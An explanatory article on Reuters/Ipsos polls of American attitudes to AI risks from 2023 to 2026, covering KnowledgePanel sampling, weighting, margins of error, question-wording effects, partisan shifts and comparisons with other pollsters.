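# Reuters/Ipsos polls on what Americans think of the risks of AI

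## Who runs the polls and how respondents are chosen

The news agency Reuters commissions the Reuters/Ipsos polls, and the polling company Ipsos conducts them. They are national surveys of American adults, and most of the questions are about elections, the president and current political issues. Since May 2023, several of the surveys have also included questions about artificial intelligence (AI). In the best known of these, from August 2025, 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

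The partnership dates from March 19, 2009, when Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Reuters, named Ipsos its international polling agency of record. Ipsos (2009) described a plan for regular polls in many countries, with Reuters reporting the results. This arrangement partly explains why the figures are so widely reported. Reuters supplies stories to other news outlets, and outlets that write their own versions repeat the same percentages, as The Hill (2023) did with the first AI poll. The AI polls of 2023 and 2025 each had more than 4,400 respondents.

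AI takes up a small part of each questionnaire. Ipsos publishes a topline for every poll, a document with each question's exact wording and the percentage giving each answer. The August 2025 topline from Ipsos (2025) opens with voter registration and approval of President Trump. The AI questions begin on page 31, right after items on a recession, Social Security and the stock market, and questions on tariffs, Ukraine and Gaza come later. The May 2023 poll was titled "2024 Primary, Debt Ceiling & Issues Survey". In a smaller poll in May 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked which party had the better plan on more than a dozen issues, including AI. This mix of topics helps because it gives people with strong feelings about AI no special reason to take part. But if the August 2025 topline follows the order of the interview, respondents reached the AI items after many questions about the country's problems,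 which may have influenced their answers.

### How Ipsos recruits its panel

Since January 2024 the respondents have come from KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's probability panel. Ipsos recruits this standing group of people by random selection, so nearly every adult in the country has a known chance of being invited. According to Ipsos (2019), the research firm Knowledge Networks owned the panel until 2011, followed by GfK, and Ipsos took it over in 2018.

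Ipsos recruits panel members from a random sample of addresses in a US Postal Service file of all residential addresses. It samples more addresses where it expects Hispanic households, young adults or people with less schooling, because these groups join less often or leave sooner, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025). Ipsos mails the invitation with a dollar in cash. A household can accept by returning a paper form, calling a toll-free number or going to a website (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2023). Interviewers then telephone some of the households that have not replied, if Ipsos has their number. Ipsos gives homes without internet access a free tablet and a data plan.

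New members fill in a series of profile surveys. Ipsos' *Panel Book* (2026) lists education, income, party identification and 2024 vote among the items, so Ipsos knows a good deal about members' politics before polling them.

Few of the households that Ipsos invites join its panel. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports 635,000 households sampled during the year and 20,354 new members, or roughly three new members per hundred households. About 3% of the 61,000 active members leave each month, so the new members roughly replace those who leave. On average, 65% of members who receive a survey complete it if it stays open for at least five days. Multiplying the recruitment and completion rates gives about two completed interviews for every hundred households invited. This calculation is rough because some of the year's new members answered letters from the year before. Ipsos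 randomly selects the households it invites, but each household decides whether to join. Ipsos (2021) acknowledged that response to the invitations had been declining, as it has for surveys generally.

### From the panel to a percentage

Ipsos selects a few thousand panel members for each poll, correcting for the panel's imbalances in advance. It first weights the members so that the panel as a whole matches the adult population on traits such as age, race, education, income, home ownership and party. It then draws members at random, with chances proportional to their weights. If young men without a degree were half as common on the panel as in the country, each would have twice the usual chance of selection.

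Some groups still answer less readily than others. In 2025, 75% of members aged 60 and over completed the surveys they received, against 57% of members on low incomes. After the interviews Ipsos therefore applies a second round of weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population. In August 2025 it matched the sample on these traits:

- gender within each of four age groups
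- race and Hispanic ethnicity
- education, in five levels
- census region, and whether the respondent lives in a metropolitan area
- household income
- party identification, including which party independents lean toward

Ipsos took the targets for everything except party from the March 2024 supplement of the Current Population Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. No census counts Democrats and Republicans, so the party targets came from the 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey, which the Pew Research Center runs every year. Any error in that survey's party figures carries over into the poll.

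If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 16% of respondents, each respondent in it counts as 20/16, or 1.25 people. When there are several traits, correcting for one slightly disturbs the others, so Ipsos uses a procedure called raking, which adjusts for each trait in turn and repeats until they all match the adult population. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sampling and Weighting Methodology*, the company then examines the most extreme weights and trims them where necessary, so that no single respondent counts for too much.

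### The margin of error in August 2025

Ipsos interviewed 4,446 adults between August 13 and 18, 2025, and reported a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is the range around a result within which random sampling alone would usually place the true figure. It follows from three numbers:

1.96 × √(1.11 × 0.25 / 4,446) ≈ 0.0155, or about 1.5 points

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for a question that splits the public in half, where sampling error is largest. For a result of 77%, the same formula gives a margin of error of 1.3 points. The 1.11 is the design effect, which measures the precision lost to weighting. The usual formula for it, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is n × Σw² / (Σw)², where n is the number of respondents and w is each one's weight. It equals 1 if everyone has the same weight. A design effect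 of 1.11 means that the 4,446 interviews give about the same precision as 4,005 from a sample that needed no weighting.

Results for a single party have a larger margin of error because they come from fewer people. The sample had 1,346 Democrats, 1,393 Republicans and 1,197 independents. The same formula and design effect give margins of 2.8 points for Democrats, 2.8 for Republicans and 3.0 for independents. The full sample is 3.3 times the size of the Democratic group, so the Democratic margin is about 1.8 times as large, the square root of 3.3. A comparison between the two parties carries the error of both, so a gap between them has to exceed about four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In the May 2026 poll of 1,271 respondents, Ipsos put the margins at 5.0 points for Republicans and 5.5 for Democrats, so the gap has to exceed seven points.

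All of this covers only sampling error. In the methodology of *Core Political Data* (2024), a poll from early 2024, Ipsos also lists coverage error and measurement error as possibilities. Coverage error arises when the poll cannot reach part of the population. For example, Ipsos conducted the August 2025 survey in English, although about 3,700 panel members take surveys in Spanish. Measurement error comes from the questions, because changing a question's wording or its place in the questionnaire can change the resulting percentage. The low acceptance rate raises a third problem, nonresponse. If people who join panels differ from people who throw the letter away, and the difference is unrelated to age, income or party, weighting will not remove it.

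The Ipsos study *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel* (Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues, 2026) tested the panel's accuracy by comparing answers from samples in the summer and winter of 2025 with government surveys on matters such as health insurance, cars, military service and volunteering. The study was partly a response to concern across the industry that political attitudes affect who joins panels and who answers. With the current method, the panel's results differed from the government figures by an average of 2.2 points. Chance alone would produce an average difference of less than one point in samples of that size (between about 1,800 and 2,500 people), so most of the difference must come from something else. An earlier assessment, which used a somewhat different method, found an average difference of 3.3 points.

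These results are respectable, but Ipsos was testing its own product, and the tests covered facts about people's lives. It is harder to establish whether the panel is as accurate on opinions about AI, because no government survey provides a true figure for comparison. The closest evidence is a University of Oregon test that Ipsos cites in its memorandum on representativeness. The test found no sign that attitudes toward regulation affect how likely people are to join the panel or answer its surveys. For the headline AI figures, a total error of two or three points is a more realistic assumption than 1.5.

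### The opt-in polls before 2024

The May 2023 poll had almost the same number of respondents, 4,415, but Ipsos recruited them differently. According to the topline (Ipsos, 2023), they came from Ipsos's ordinary online panel, partner companies' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing other websites. Ipsos classed the survey among "online non-probability polls", meaning that respondents opted in and were not selected at random from the population.

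A margin of error assumes random selection, and Ipsos stated that the concept does not apply to polls of people who chose to join online panels. It reported a credibility interval of 1.8 points instead. This interval depends on a model, although readers tend to treat it as a margin of error. It is valid only if, after weighting, panel members answer like everyone else.

This poll also needed heavier weighting. Its design effect was 1.5, so the 4,415 interviews were about as precise as 2,940 unweighted ones. With that design effect, the formula above gives 1.8 points, which matches the interval that Ipsos reported. The same paragraph of the methodology also gives a figure of 3.3 points "adjusted" for the design effect, which the standard formula does not produce. Because 3.3 equals 1.8 plus 1.5, Ipsos appears to have added the design effect to the interval by mistake, and 1.8 is the figure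 to use.

Opt-in samples have done poorly in the comparisons that Ipsos cites. David Yeager, Jon Krosnick and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to two probability samples and seven opt-in samples and checked the answers against outside benchmarks. The opt-in samples were always less accurate, even after weighting. Ipsos sells access to the probability panel and so has an interest in this finding, though the study appeared in an academic journal. People in opt-in panels are also more likely than the general population to call themselves early adopters, who like to try new products and technology before their friends do. Early adopters might worry less about AI than other people, in which case the May 2023 poll would have understated concern. The size of any such effect is unknown.

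Reuters/Ipsos polls changed method around the start of 2024. The online polls had reported credibility intervals since at least July 2016, when Ipsos (2016) used one for a survey of 2,157 people. Ipsos (2023) still reported one for the poll of December 5–11, 2023. For the next large survey, of January 3–9, 2024, Ipsos (2024) named KnowledgePanel as the source and gave a margin of error. The smaller political poll had also changed method by January 26–28.

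| Poll | Adults | Where respondents came from | Design effect | Precision reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9–15, 2023 | 4,415 | Opt-in online sources | 1.5 | Credibility interval, 1.8 points |
| January 3–9, 2024 | 4,677 | KnowledgePanel | 1.15 | Margin of error, 1.54 points |
| August 13–18, 2025 | 4,446 | KnowledgePanel | 1.11 | Margin of error, 1.5 points |

Ipsos also seems to have defined "Democrats" and "Republicans" somewhat differently in the two AI polls. In May 2023 it asked only Republicans and independents, including independents who lean toward a party, about the Republican nomination. Because 397 people in the Democratic column answered that question, the column must have included independents who lean Democratic. Ipsos counted only 477 people as independents in that poll, compared with 1,197 in August 2025, when it apparently counted most leaners as independents.

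### Publication in two stages

Reuters reports the results first, and Ipsos follows with a press release and the topline. Interviewing for the August 2025 poll ended on August 18. Ipsos's release, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), came out on August 25, after Reuters had run its story. In January 2024, the release also came a week after the last interview. Until Ipsos publishes, other outlets have little beyond the figures Reuters chose to report.

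The Reuters story on the first AI poll appeared on May 17, 2023, two days after the last interview. Ars Technica, in *Poll* (2023), reported the main figures but said it had no access to the methodology or raw results at press time. It could not tell whether the pollsters had defined AI for respondents. The items in the topline refer to "artificial intelligence (AI)" without defining it.

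## What the August 2025 poll asked and found

Ipsos asked 13 questions about AI in August 2025. In four, respondents rated their concern about a particular effect of AI, such as job losses. In eight, they chose how far they agreed or disagreed with a statement. The last, which comes several pages later in the topline, was about a policy of placing fewer restrictions on AI.

The table follows the order of the Ipsos topline and stays close to its wording. The totals are nets, meaning that Ipsos added two answers, such as "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned". The column after the total gives the stronger answer alone.

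| Question | Total | "Very" or "strongly" | Opposite answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently | 71% | 30% | 28% | 78% | 70% | 67% | Not offered |
| Concerned about the amount of electricity AI requires | 61% | 28% | 37% | 69% | 55% | 61% | Not offered |
| Concerned about AI being used to cause political chaos by our rivals | 77% | 41% | 21% | 85% | 78% | 76% | Not offered |
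| Concerned about people replacing in-person relationships with AI companions | 66% | 33% | 33% | 68% | 69% | 64% | Not offered |
| Agree that AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately cannot control | 67% | 30% | 14% | 72% | 67% | 68% | 18% |
| Agree that AI is bad for humanity | 47% | 16% | 31% | 49% | 49% | 45% | 20% |
| Agree that AI's uncontrollable effects could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind | 58% | 24% | 20% | 65% | 58% | 57% | 20% |
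| Agree that AI could one day be a source of companionship or emotional support | 37% | 9% | 39% | 39% | 36% | 38% | 23% |
| Agree that AI will improve education | 36% | 7% | 40% | 39% | 38% | 36% | 23% |
| Agree that the government should NOT use AI to determine the target of a military strike | 48% | 29% | 24% | 55% | 45% | 48% | 26% |
| Agree that the government should regulate AI to ensure economic stability | 61% | 25% | 17% | 69% | 62% | 60% | 21% |
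| Agree that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety | 68% | 33% | 14% | 78% | 69% | 67% | 16% |
| Support placing fewer restrictions on how AI systems are developed and used | 26% | 6% | 70% | 22% | 31% | 27% | Not offered |

The three party columns leave out 510 respondents, who presumably named another party or none. These respondents seem to have answered "don't know" or skipped questions more often than the rest, so some totals are lower than the party columns would suggest. For example, 58% of all respondents agreed that AI may risk the future of humankind, compared with 65%, 58% and 57% in the three party groups.

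### Strong and mild concern

Political chaos worried the most people, with 41% very concerned and 36% somewhat concerned. Permanent job losses came second at 71%, with 30% very concerned and 41% somewhat concerned. Job losses ranked third by the share who were very concerned, behind political chaos and the replacement of in-person relationships with AI companions.

Ipsos used the same scale for four worries unrelated to AI, which provide a baseline. Of those polled, 78% were concerned about Social Security not being there when they need it (46% very concerned), 73% about a recession (36%), 60% about unauthorized immigration (33%) and 58% about the stock market (19%). A majority was concerned about each of the eight subjects, so a majority alone is weak evidence of special alarm about AI. But nearly as many people were concerned about permanent job losses from AI as about a recession. Unemployment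 was only 4.2% at the time, as the Reuters reporters Lange and Alper noted.

The concern questions had no "don't know" option, and only 1% or 2% of respondents skipped them. Ipsos did offer that option on the eight statements about AI, and between 16% and 26% of respondents chose it for each. Some people who answered "somewhat concerned" about jobs or electricity may therefore have picked a moderate answer without having a real opinion, but the topline doesn't show how many.

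It is also unclear what people mean by "concerned". The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents may be rating how probable an outcome is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who considers permanent mass unemployment unlikely but disastrous could reasonably answer "very concerned", so the 71% who were concerned about permanent job losses include an unknown number who did not expect them. Rethink Priorities tried to isolate anxiety by asking 2,444 adults in April 2023 how much they worried about AI in their daily lives. It estimated that 72% of the public worried only a little or not at all, though this was early in the public debate.

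The question about chaos is also ambiguous, because Ipsos asked about chaos caused "by our rivals" without specifying who the rivals were. Some respondents may have thought of foreign governments and others of the opposing party. Lange and Alper left the phrase out of their story.

### Agreement with statements about AI

In the poll, 67% of respondents agreed that AI will have consequences beyond human control, and 14% disagreed. Fewer (47%) agreed that AI is bad for humanity, while 31% disagreed and 20% did not know. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether AI will improve education and whether it could one day provide companionship or emotional support. People could agree with the companionship statement because they expect others to turn to AI for company, and still dislike the prospect.

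The statement on military strikes drew the most "don't know" answers, 26%. It contained "NOT", so respondents who wanted the government to use AI to choose targets had to disagree with a negative. Double negatives can confuse respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. The 48% to 24% result probably reflects some confusion as well as real uncertainty.

All eight statements are also open to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, especially if they know little about the subject or are not paying close attention. Pew Research Center describes the bias as more common among people with less education and information, and stronger when an interviewer is present, though this survey was conducted online without one. Pew recommends asking people to choose between two opposing statements instead.

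Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured agreement bias in an experiment they also ran in August 2025. They randomly showed each respondent either a claim about a recent election or its opposite. Without agreement bias, the share who agree with a claim should match the share who disagree with its opposite. On a panel with many careless or fraudulent respondents, measured belief in the claim was 12 points higher with the original wording than with the reversed one. On a better panel the difference was five points, and it was largest when respondents could answer "not sure". The earlier experiment they were replicating had found a difference of 15 points.

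These figures allow a rough correction of the Reuters/Ipsos results. If the two wordings bias answers equally in opposite directions, a five-point difference means that agreement is about 2.5 points too high and disagreement 2.5 points too low, so the lead of agreement over disagreement shrinks by five points. For "bad for humanity", the lead falls from 16 points to 11, or to 1 with the largest estimate, 15 points. For "may risk the future of humankind", it falls from 38 points to 33, or to 23 with the largest estimate. For consequences beyond human control, it would still be at least 38 points. The correction is approximate because Cruz and colleagues used factual claims about elections and did not test KnowledgePanel.

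The poll also contains evidence that respondents did not agree indiscriminately. Slightly more people disagreed than agreed that AI will improve education, although agreement bias would have favored this statement just as it favored the pessimistic ones. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey with more balanced wording, also found more pessimism than optimism. It was conducted in the same week with an opt-in sample and asked respondents to choose among several views of AI's effect on society. The drawbacks outweigh the benefits according to 36%, while 25% said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This 11-point lead equals the corrected lead for "bad for humanity", but the questions differ and the exact match is probably a coincidence.

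The concern questions avoid this bias because respondents answer with a degree of concern. A literature review, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, calls such scales "item-specific" and cites several studies in which they measured opinion better than agree/disagree scales did.

### Why "may risk" is not a probability

Agreeing with the statement about the future of humankind means only that a respondent considers the danger possible. The statement was that AI's effects "could" be so harmful that it "may risk" humanity's future, so a person could agree whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 60%. The results fit this reading, since 58% agreed with the statement while only 47% agreed that AI is bad for humanity. At least a tenth of respondents must have agreed with the first statement but not the second.

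Questions about likelihood produce different numbers, which also depend on the wording. In the 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters considered extinction from AI likely. Android Central (2025) covered a survey for Yahoo in which most Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity "one day", with no deadline. These polls cannot be used to convert the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 58% into a probability, because the Reuters/Ipsos question did not measure likelihood.

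### Support for regulation

Sixty-eight percent of respondents agreed that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% agreed that it should do so to ensure economic stability. Both statements named a benefit of regulation but no drawback, and mentioning a drawback can change answers considerably. In an example from Pew Research Center, 68% of Americans in January 2003 favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Ipsos did not ask whether people would still want AI regulation if it meant, say, slower medical research or higher prices. It also did not specify what regulation would involve, so those who agreed with the public safety statement may include people who want mandatory safety tests and people who want only labels on AI-generated images.

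The position of the two statements may also have helped. If Ipsos asked the questions in the order the topline lists them, respondents had just considered job losses, political chaos and a threat to humankind. Question order can have a large effect. In one Pew Research Center experiment, 88% were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked right after a question about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% otherwise.

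The question on fewer restrictions is a partial check on these problems. Respondents who favored regulation had to oppose the proposal, so a habit of saying yes would have reduced the measured support for regulation. In the topline, questions on natural disasters, the Epstein case and immigration also separate this question from the other AI items. Still, 70% opposed fewer restrictions and 26% supported them, so agreement bias cannot account for most of the support for regulation.

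The 70% is less comparable with the 68% than it looks, because Ipsos offered no "don't know" option on this question and only 4% skipped it. Leaving out the people who gave no opinion makes the comparison fairer:

- On public safety, 83% of those with an opinion favored regulation (68 out of 82).
- On economic stability, 78% did (61 out of 78).
- On fewer restrictions, 73% took the side of regulation (70 out of 96).

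Support for regulation was thus 5 to 10 points lower when respondents had to express it by opposing fewer restrictions. Agreement bias could explain the difference, but so could the lack of a "don't know" option, which forced undecided people to pick a side, or the lack of an attractive purpose, such as public safety, in the question. The poll cannot separate these explanations. People satisfied with the existing rules would also oppose fewer restrictions, so their opposition does not necessarily mean they want new ones. The opposition was fairly mild, with 40% somewhat opposed and 30% strongly opposed.

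### Differences between the parties

Ipsos described support for regulation as bipartisan in its press release. The topline results show that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favored regulation for public safety and for economic stability, and opposed fewer restrictions. Among Republicans, 69% favored regulation for public safety, 62% favored it for economic stability and 67% opposed fewer restrictions.

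The parties differed by an average of about six points across the 13 AI questions. The gap was three points or less, which could be due to chance, on the four questions about AI companions replacing relationships, AI as a source of companionship, AI's effect on education and whether AI is bad for humanity. The widest gap was 14 points, on electricity use. The parties differed far more on other subjects in the same survey.

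| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of President Trump's performance | 5% | 86% | 81 |
| Illegal immigrants should be in detention camps while awaiting deportation hearings | 12% | 71% | 59 |
| Higher tariffs are a good idea even if prices increase | 9% | 62% | 53 |
| Climate change is making extreme heatwaves more frequent | 89% | 37% | 52 |
| Cut programs like Medicaid and food stamps to lower taxes | 11% | 59% | 48 |
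| Israel's military response in Gaza has been excessive | 82% | 38% | 44 |
| Concerned about AI's electricity use | 69% | 55% | 14 |
| Regulate AI to ensure public safety | 78% | 69% | 9 |

The parties were also close on subjects other than AI. For example, 81% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans valued democratic elections even if their own party sometimes loses. Most of the large gaps were on policies that one party has publicly supported or opposed for years. AI had no comparable history as a party issue, which may be why Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about it.

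Most Republicans were on the same side as most Democrats, but on some questions the parties differed more in how strongly they held their views. Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to oppose fewer restrictions, and 19 points more likely to oppose them strongly (41% against 22%). They were 7 points more likely to be concerned about political chaos, and 17 points more likely to be very concerned (54% against 37%).

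## Whether opinion changed between 2023 and 2026

Concern about AI rose modestly between 2023 and 2026, and most of the rise probably came after August 2025. Opinion changed more within the parties than in the public as a whole. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, but by August 2025 Democrats were more worried on most of the questions that allow a comparison.

Ipsos has repeated few of its AI questions, so most of the results below have no earlier figure. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported the August and September 2026 results for Reuters. The November figures come from EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which took them from The Independent. The other figures are from the Ipsos toplines.

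| Poll | Respondents | Main results on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 9–15, 2023 | 4,415 adults (opt-in) | 61% agreed that AI may risk the future of humankind, 22% disagreed and 17% didn't know; 68% were concerned about its increased use |
| August 13–18, 2025 | 4,446 adults | 58% agreed that AI may risk the future of humankind, 20% disagreed and 20% didn't know |
| March 20–22, 2026 | 1,272 adults | 36% saw a negative impact on society, 9% a positive one and 54% a mix |
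| June 3–8, 2026 | 4,531 adults | 73% were concerned about the increased use of AI; 53% were concerned that it could put them or someone in their household out of work |
| August 2026 | Number not reported | 36% saw a negative impact on society |
| September 17–20, 2026 | 1,277 adults | 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm; 55% called a slowdown good and 13% bad; 39% saw a negative impact on society |
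| November 2026 | Registered voters, number not reported | 56% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved |

### The risk to humanity, 2023 and 2025

In August 2025, Ipsos repeated three statements from the May 2023 poll word for word. The lead in this table is the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed.

| Statement | Agree, 2023 | Agree, 2025 | Disagree, 2023 | Disagree, 2025 | Lead, 2023 | Lead, 2025 |
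|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have consequences that people cannot control | 67% | 67% | 18% | 14% | 49 | 53 |
| AI is bad for humanity | 52% | 47% | 29% | 31% | 23 | 16 |
| AI may risk the future of humankind | 61% | 58% | 22% | 20% | 39 | 38 |

The share who saw a risk to humankind fell by three points. Treating the 2023 sample as random, the margins of error for this question are 1.8 and 1.5 points in the two polls. The margin for the change is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.3 points, so the fall is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

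Agreement and disagreement both fell between 2023 and 2025, while more people answered "don't know" or skipped the question. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% agreed in 2023 and 74% in 2025, so the fall in agreement doesn't show that people became less worried.

On the other two statements, the lead grew by four points for consequences beyond human control and shrank by seven for "bad for humanity", where strong agreement fell from 22% to 16%. This last change is well outside sampling error, and some people may really have come to see AI more favorably as they got used to it. But Ipsos had switched from opt-in samples to KnowledgePanel in the meantime, which alone could have moved a result by several points. Together, the three statements show no clear trend between 2023 and 2025.

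### Concern about the increased use of AI

In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) repeated a May 2023 question about "the increased use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)", with the same wording and answer options. This is the longest gap between askings of any of the questions. The share who were concerned rose from 68% to 73%, and the share who were very concerned rose from 33% to 38%. The share who were not concerned fell from 25% to 18%. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) described the 73% as slightly higher than the earlier figure. The margin of error for the change is about 2.1 points, so a five-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

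The new sampling method is a possible explanation, since the 2023 opt-in sample may have understated concern. However, Ipsos made the same switch between the 2023 and 2025 polls, and agreement with the three statements didn't rise then. If KnowledgePanel members were more worried about AI than opt-in respondents, agreement should have risen too, unless the public was becoming less worried at the same time.

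The questions around this one also changed, and that change is harder to dismiss. In 2023 it was the first AI question in the Ipsos topline, in a list of worries that also included immigration, a default on the national debt and gun violence. In the June 2026 topline it follows a series of questions on data centers, including whether respondents would accept one in their own community. The other worries in its list were about AI raising electricity prices and eliminating jobs. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had already been answering questions about the drawbacks of AI. A five-point effect from question order would not be unusual.

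Concern about AI probably did rise, because other pollsters who kept their methods constant also found opinion worsening after 2025. The Reuters/Ipsos polls alone cannot show by how much.

The results on electricity, for example, can't be compared directly. In August 2025, 61% of respondents were concerned about the amount of electricity AI requires. In June 2026, 77% were concerned that AI's electricity use "could make electricity more expensive". Only the second question mentions higher prices, so the 16-point difference may have little to do with changing opinion.

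### The effect on society, March to September 2026

Lange reported that in September 2026, 39% of respondents saw AI's impact on society as negative, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The March figure was also 36%, according to Ipsos (2026).

With about 1,270 respondents and a design effect like the one in March (1.04), each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. If the August sample was of similar size, the margin for the change is:

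√(2.7² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.8 points

A rise of three points is within that margin. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would differ by three points or more about one time in eight. The size of the August sample is uncertain because Ipsos conducted two polls for Reuters around that time. One ran from July 29 to August 3, according to Ipsos (2026), and the other from August 14 to 17, according to Ipsos' *Know the New America & Beyond* (2026). Even with 4,500 respondents in August, the margin for the change would be 3.1 points, slightly more than the rise.

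The share of positive answers also rose, from 9% in March to 11% in September, so the lead of negative over positive answers barely changed, from 27 points to 28. September's negative share was the highest so far, but there were few earlier readings to compare it with.

The two polls may also have offered different answer options. In March, 54% chose "mix of positive and negative", 1% skipped the question and Ipsos offered no "not sure" option. Lange wrote that everyone who didn't answer "negative" or "positive" in September was unsure or gave no answer. If Ipsos kept the March options, most of those people probably chose the mixed answer, and Lange described them incorrectly. If Ipsos replaced the mixed option, the September and March results are not comparable.

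### How the parties changed places

The first Reuters story, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, reported that 70% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw a risk to humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In June 2026 Democrats were more worried, with 61% concerned about job losses in their household, compared with 47% of Republicans.

One of these results is about humanity and the other is about jobs, so they do not establish a reversal. Democrats may have been more worried than Republicans about jobs all along. In May 2023, 70% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans agreed that companies replacing workers with AI should pay a financial penalty. It was the only AI question in that poll on which Democrats had the higher figure, and Ipsos did not ask it in August 2025.

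The repeated questions are better evidence. In this table, a positive gap means Democrats were more worried, and a negative gap means Republicans were.

| Question | Democrats, 2023 | Republicans, 2023 | Gap, 2023 | Democrats, later | Republicans, later | Gap, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about the increased use of AI (repeated June 2026) | 69% | 75% | −6 | 80% | 71% | +9 |
| AI may risk the future of humankind (repeated August 2025) | 59% | 67% | −8 | 65% | 58% | +7 |
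| AI will have consequences that people cannot control (repeated August 2025) | 67% | 72% | −5 | 72% | 67% | +5 |
| AI is bad for humanity (repeated August 2025) | 49% | 58% | −9 | 49% | 49% | 0 |

Agreement rose among Democrats relative to Republicans by between 9 and 15 points on all four questions. The margin of error for these shifts, which combines the errors of four groups of respondents, is between five and six points. On the question about the future of humankind, agreement rose by six points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. These changes mostly canceled out, so total agreement changed only slightly.

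Ipsos changed how it classified independents who lean toward a party, which might have affected these figures but is unlikely to explain the reversal. Leaners made up about 19% of the Democratic group in 2023 (397 of 2,089). If the other Democrats had already agreed at the 2025 rate of 65%, only about a third of the leaners could have agreed, because the figure for the whole group was 59%. That would make the leaners far less worried than Republicans or independents.

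The new sampling method may have contributed, but Pew Research Center found a similar pattern on its own panel. According to its September 2026 report, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

One plausible reason is the change of president. Biden was in office in May 2023, and Trump, who supports fast AI development, was in office during the later polls. Republicans may have become more comfortable with a technology their own president promotes, and Democrats less so. The polls did not ask people why they were concerned, so this is a guess. Education is a weak explanation for the gap on household job losses. Reuters mentioned that the Democratic Party attracts more college graduates, but the same story reported that this worry was spread fairly evenly across education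 levels. AI use also differs little by party, with 38% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans describing themselves as regular users.

The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In March 2026, 37% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans saw AI's impact on society as negative, a difference well within the margin of error. More than half of each party chose the mixed answer. In June, 45% of Republicans but only 30% of Democrats said rapid growth in AI use was "mainly a good thing for the country".

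### Results without an earlier figure

Most of the 2026 questions were new. They describe opinion at one moment, and the safest comparisons are between questions in the same poll.

In June 2026, 75% were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions, but only 53% were concerned that it would cost them or someone in their household a job. The respondents, the week and the answer options were the same, so the 22-point difference must come from the questions. Many people expected AI to threaten other people's work more than their own. Strong concern was also lower on the household question, at 27% compared with 41%. On that question, 22% were "not very concerned" and 15% were "not at all concerned". Reuters added these together and reported that 37% did not worry "at all".

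Neither result is directly comparable to the August 2025 finding that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. Losing "jobs in some professions" is a much milder outcome than permanent mass unemployment, and people may find it easier to believe.

The September 2026 poll took place during unusually heavy news coverage of AI. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. According to Lange, 69% of respondents had followed the news of those calls. The 55% who considered a slowdown good may include people reacting to the companies' warnings. Another 32% were unsure or didn't answer.

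Ipsos also asked in September whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%. This question tests priorities better than the August 2025 statements on regulation because respondents had to weigh safety against another goal, though it leaves out people who believe the country can do both. The preference for caution predated the September news. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) found in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China.

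In June 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned about the increased use of AI. In the September poll, 73% worried that companies had not done enough, and 73% put safety first. The matching figures are a coincidence and don't mean that the same people gave all three answers.

The November result measures opinion of Trump as well as opinion of AI. Ipsos did not ask about his performance on AI in March or June, so those polls provide no earlier figure. In June his approval among all adults ranged from 21% on inflation to 39% on immigration and crime. His 26% on AI is near the bottom of that range, although it comes from registered voters five months later. About 18% neither approved nor disapproved in November, which suggests a fair number of voters had no firm view of his AI policy.

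### What other pollsters found

Some other surveys used the same method throughout, which makes their results easier to compare over time. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In summer 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 52% of 11,201 adults were more concerned and 10% were more excited. In June 2026, the figures were 52% and 9% among 3,488 adults. Both samples came from the same probability panel, though Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it now interviews some members by telephone.

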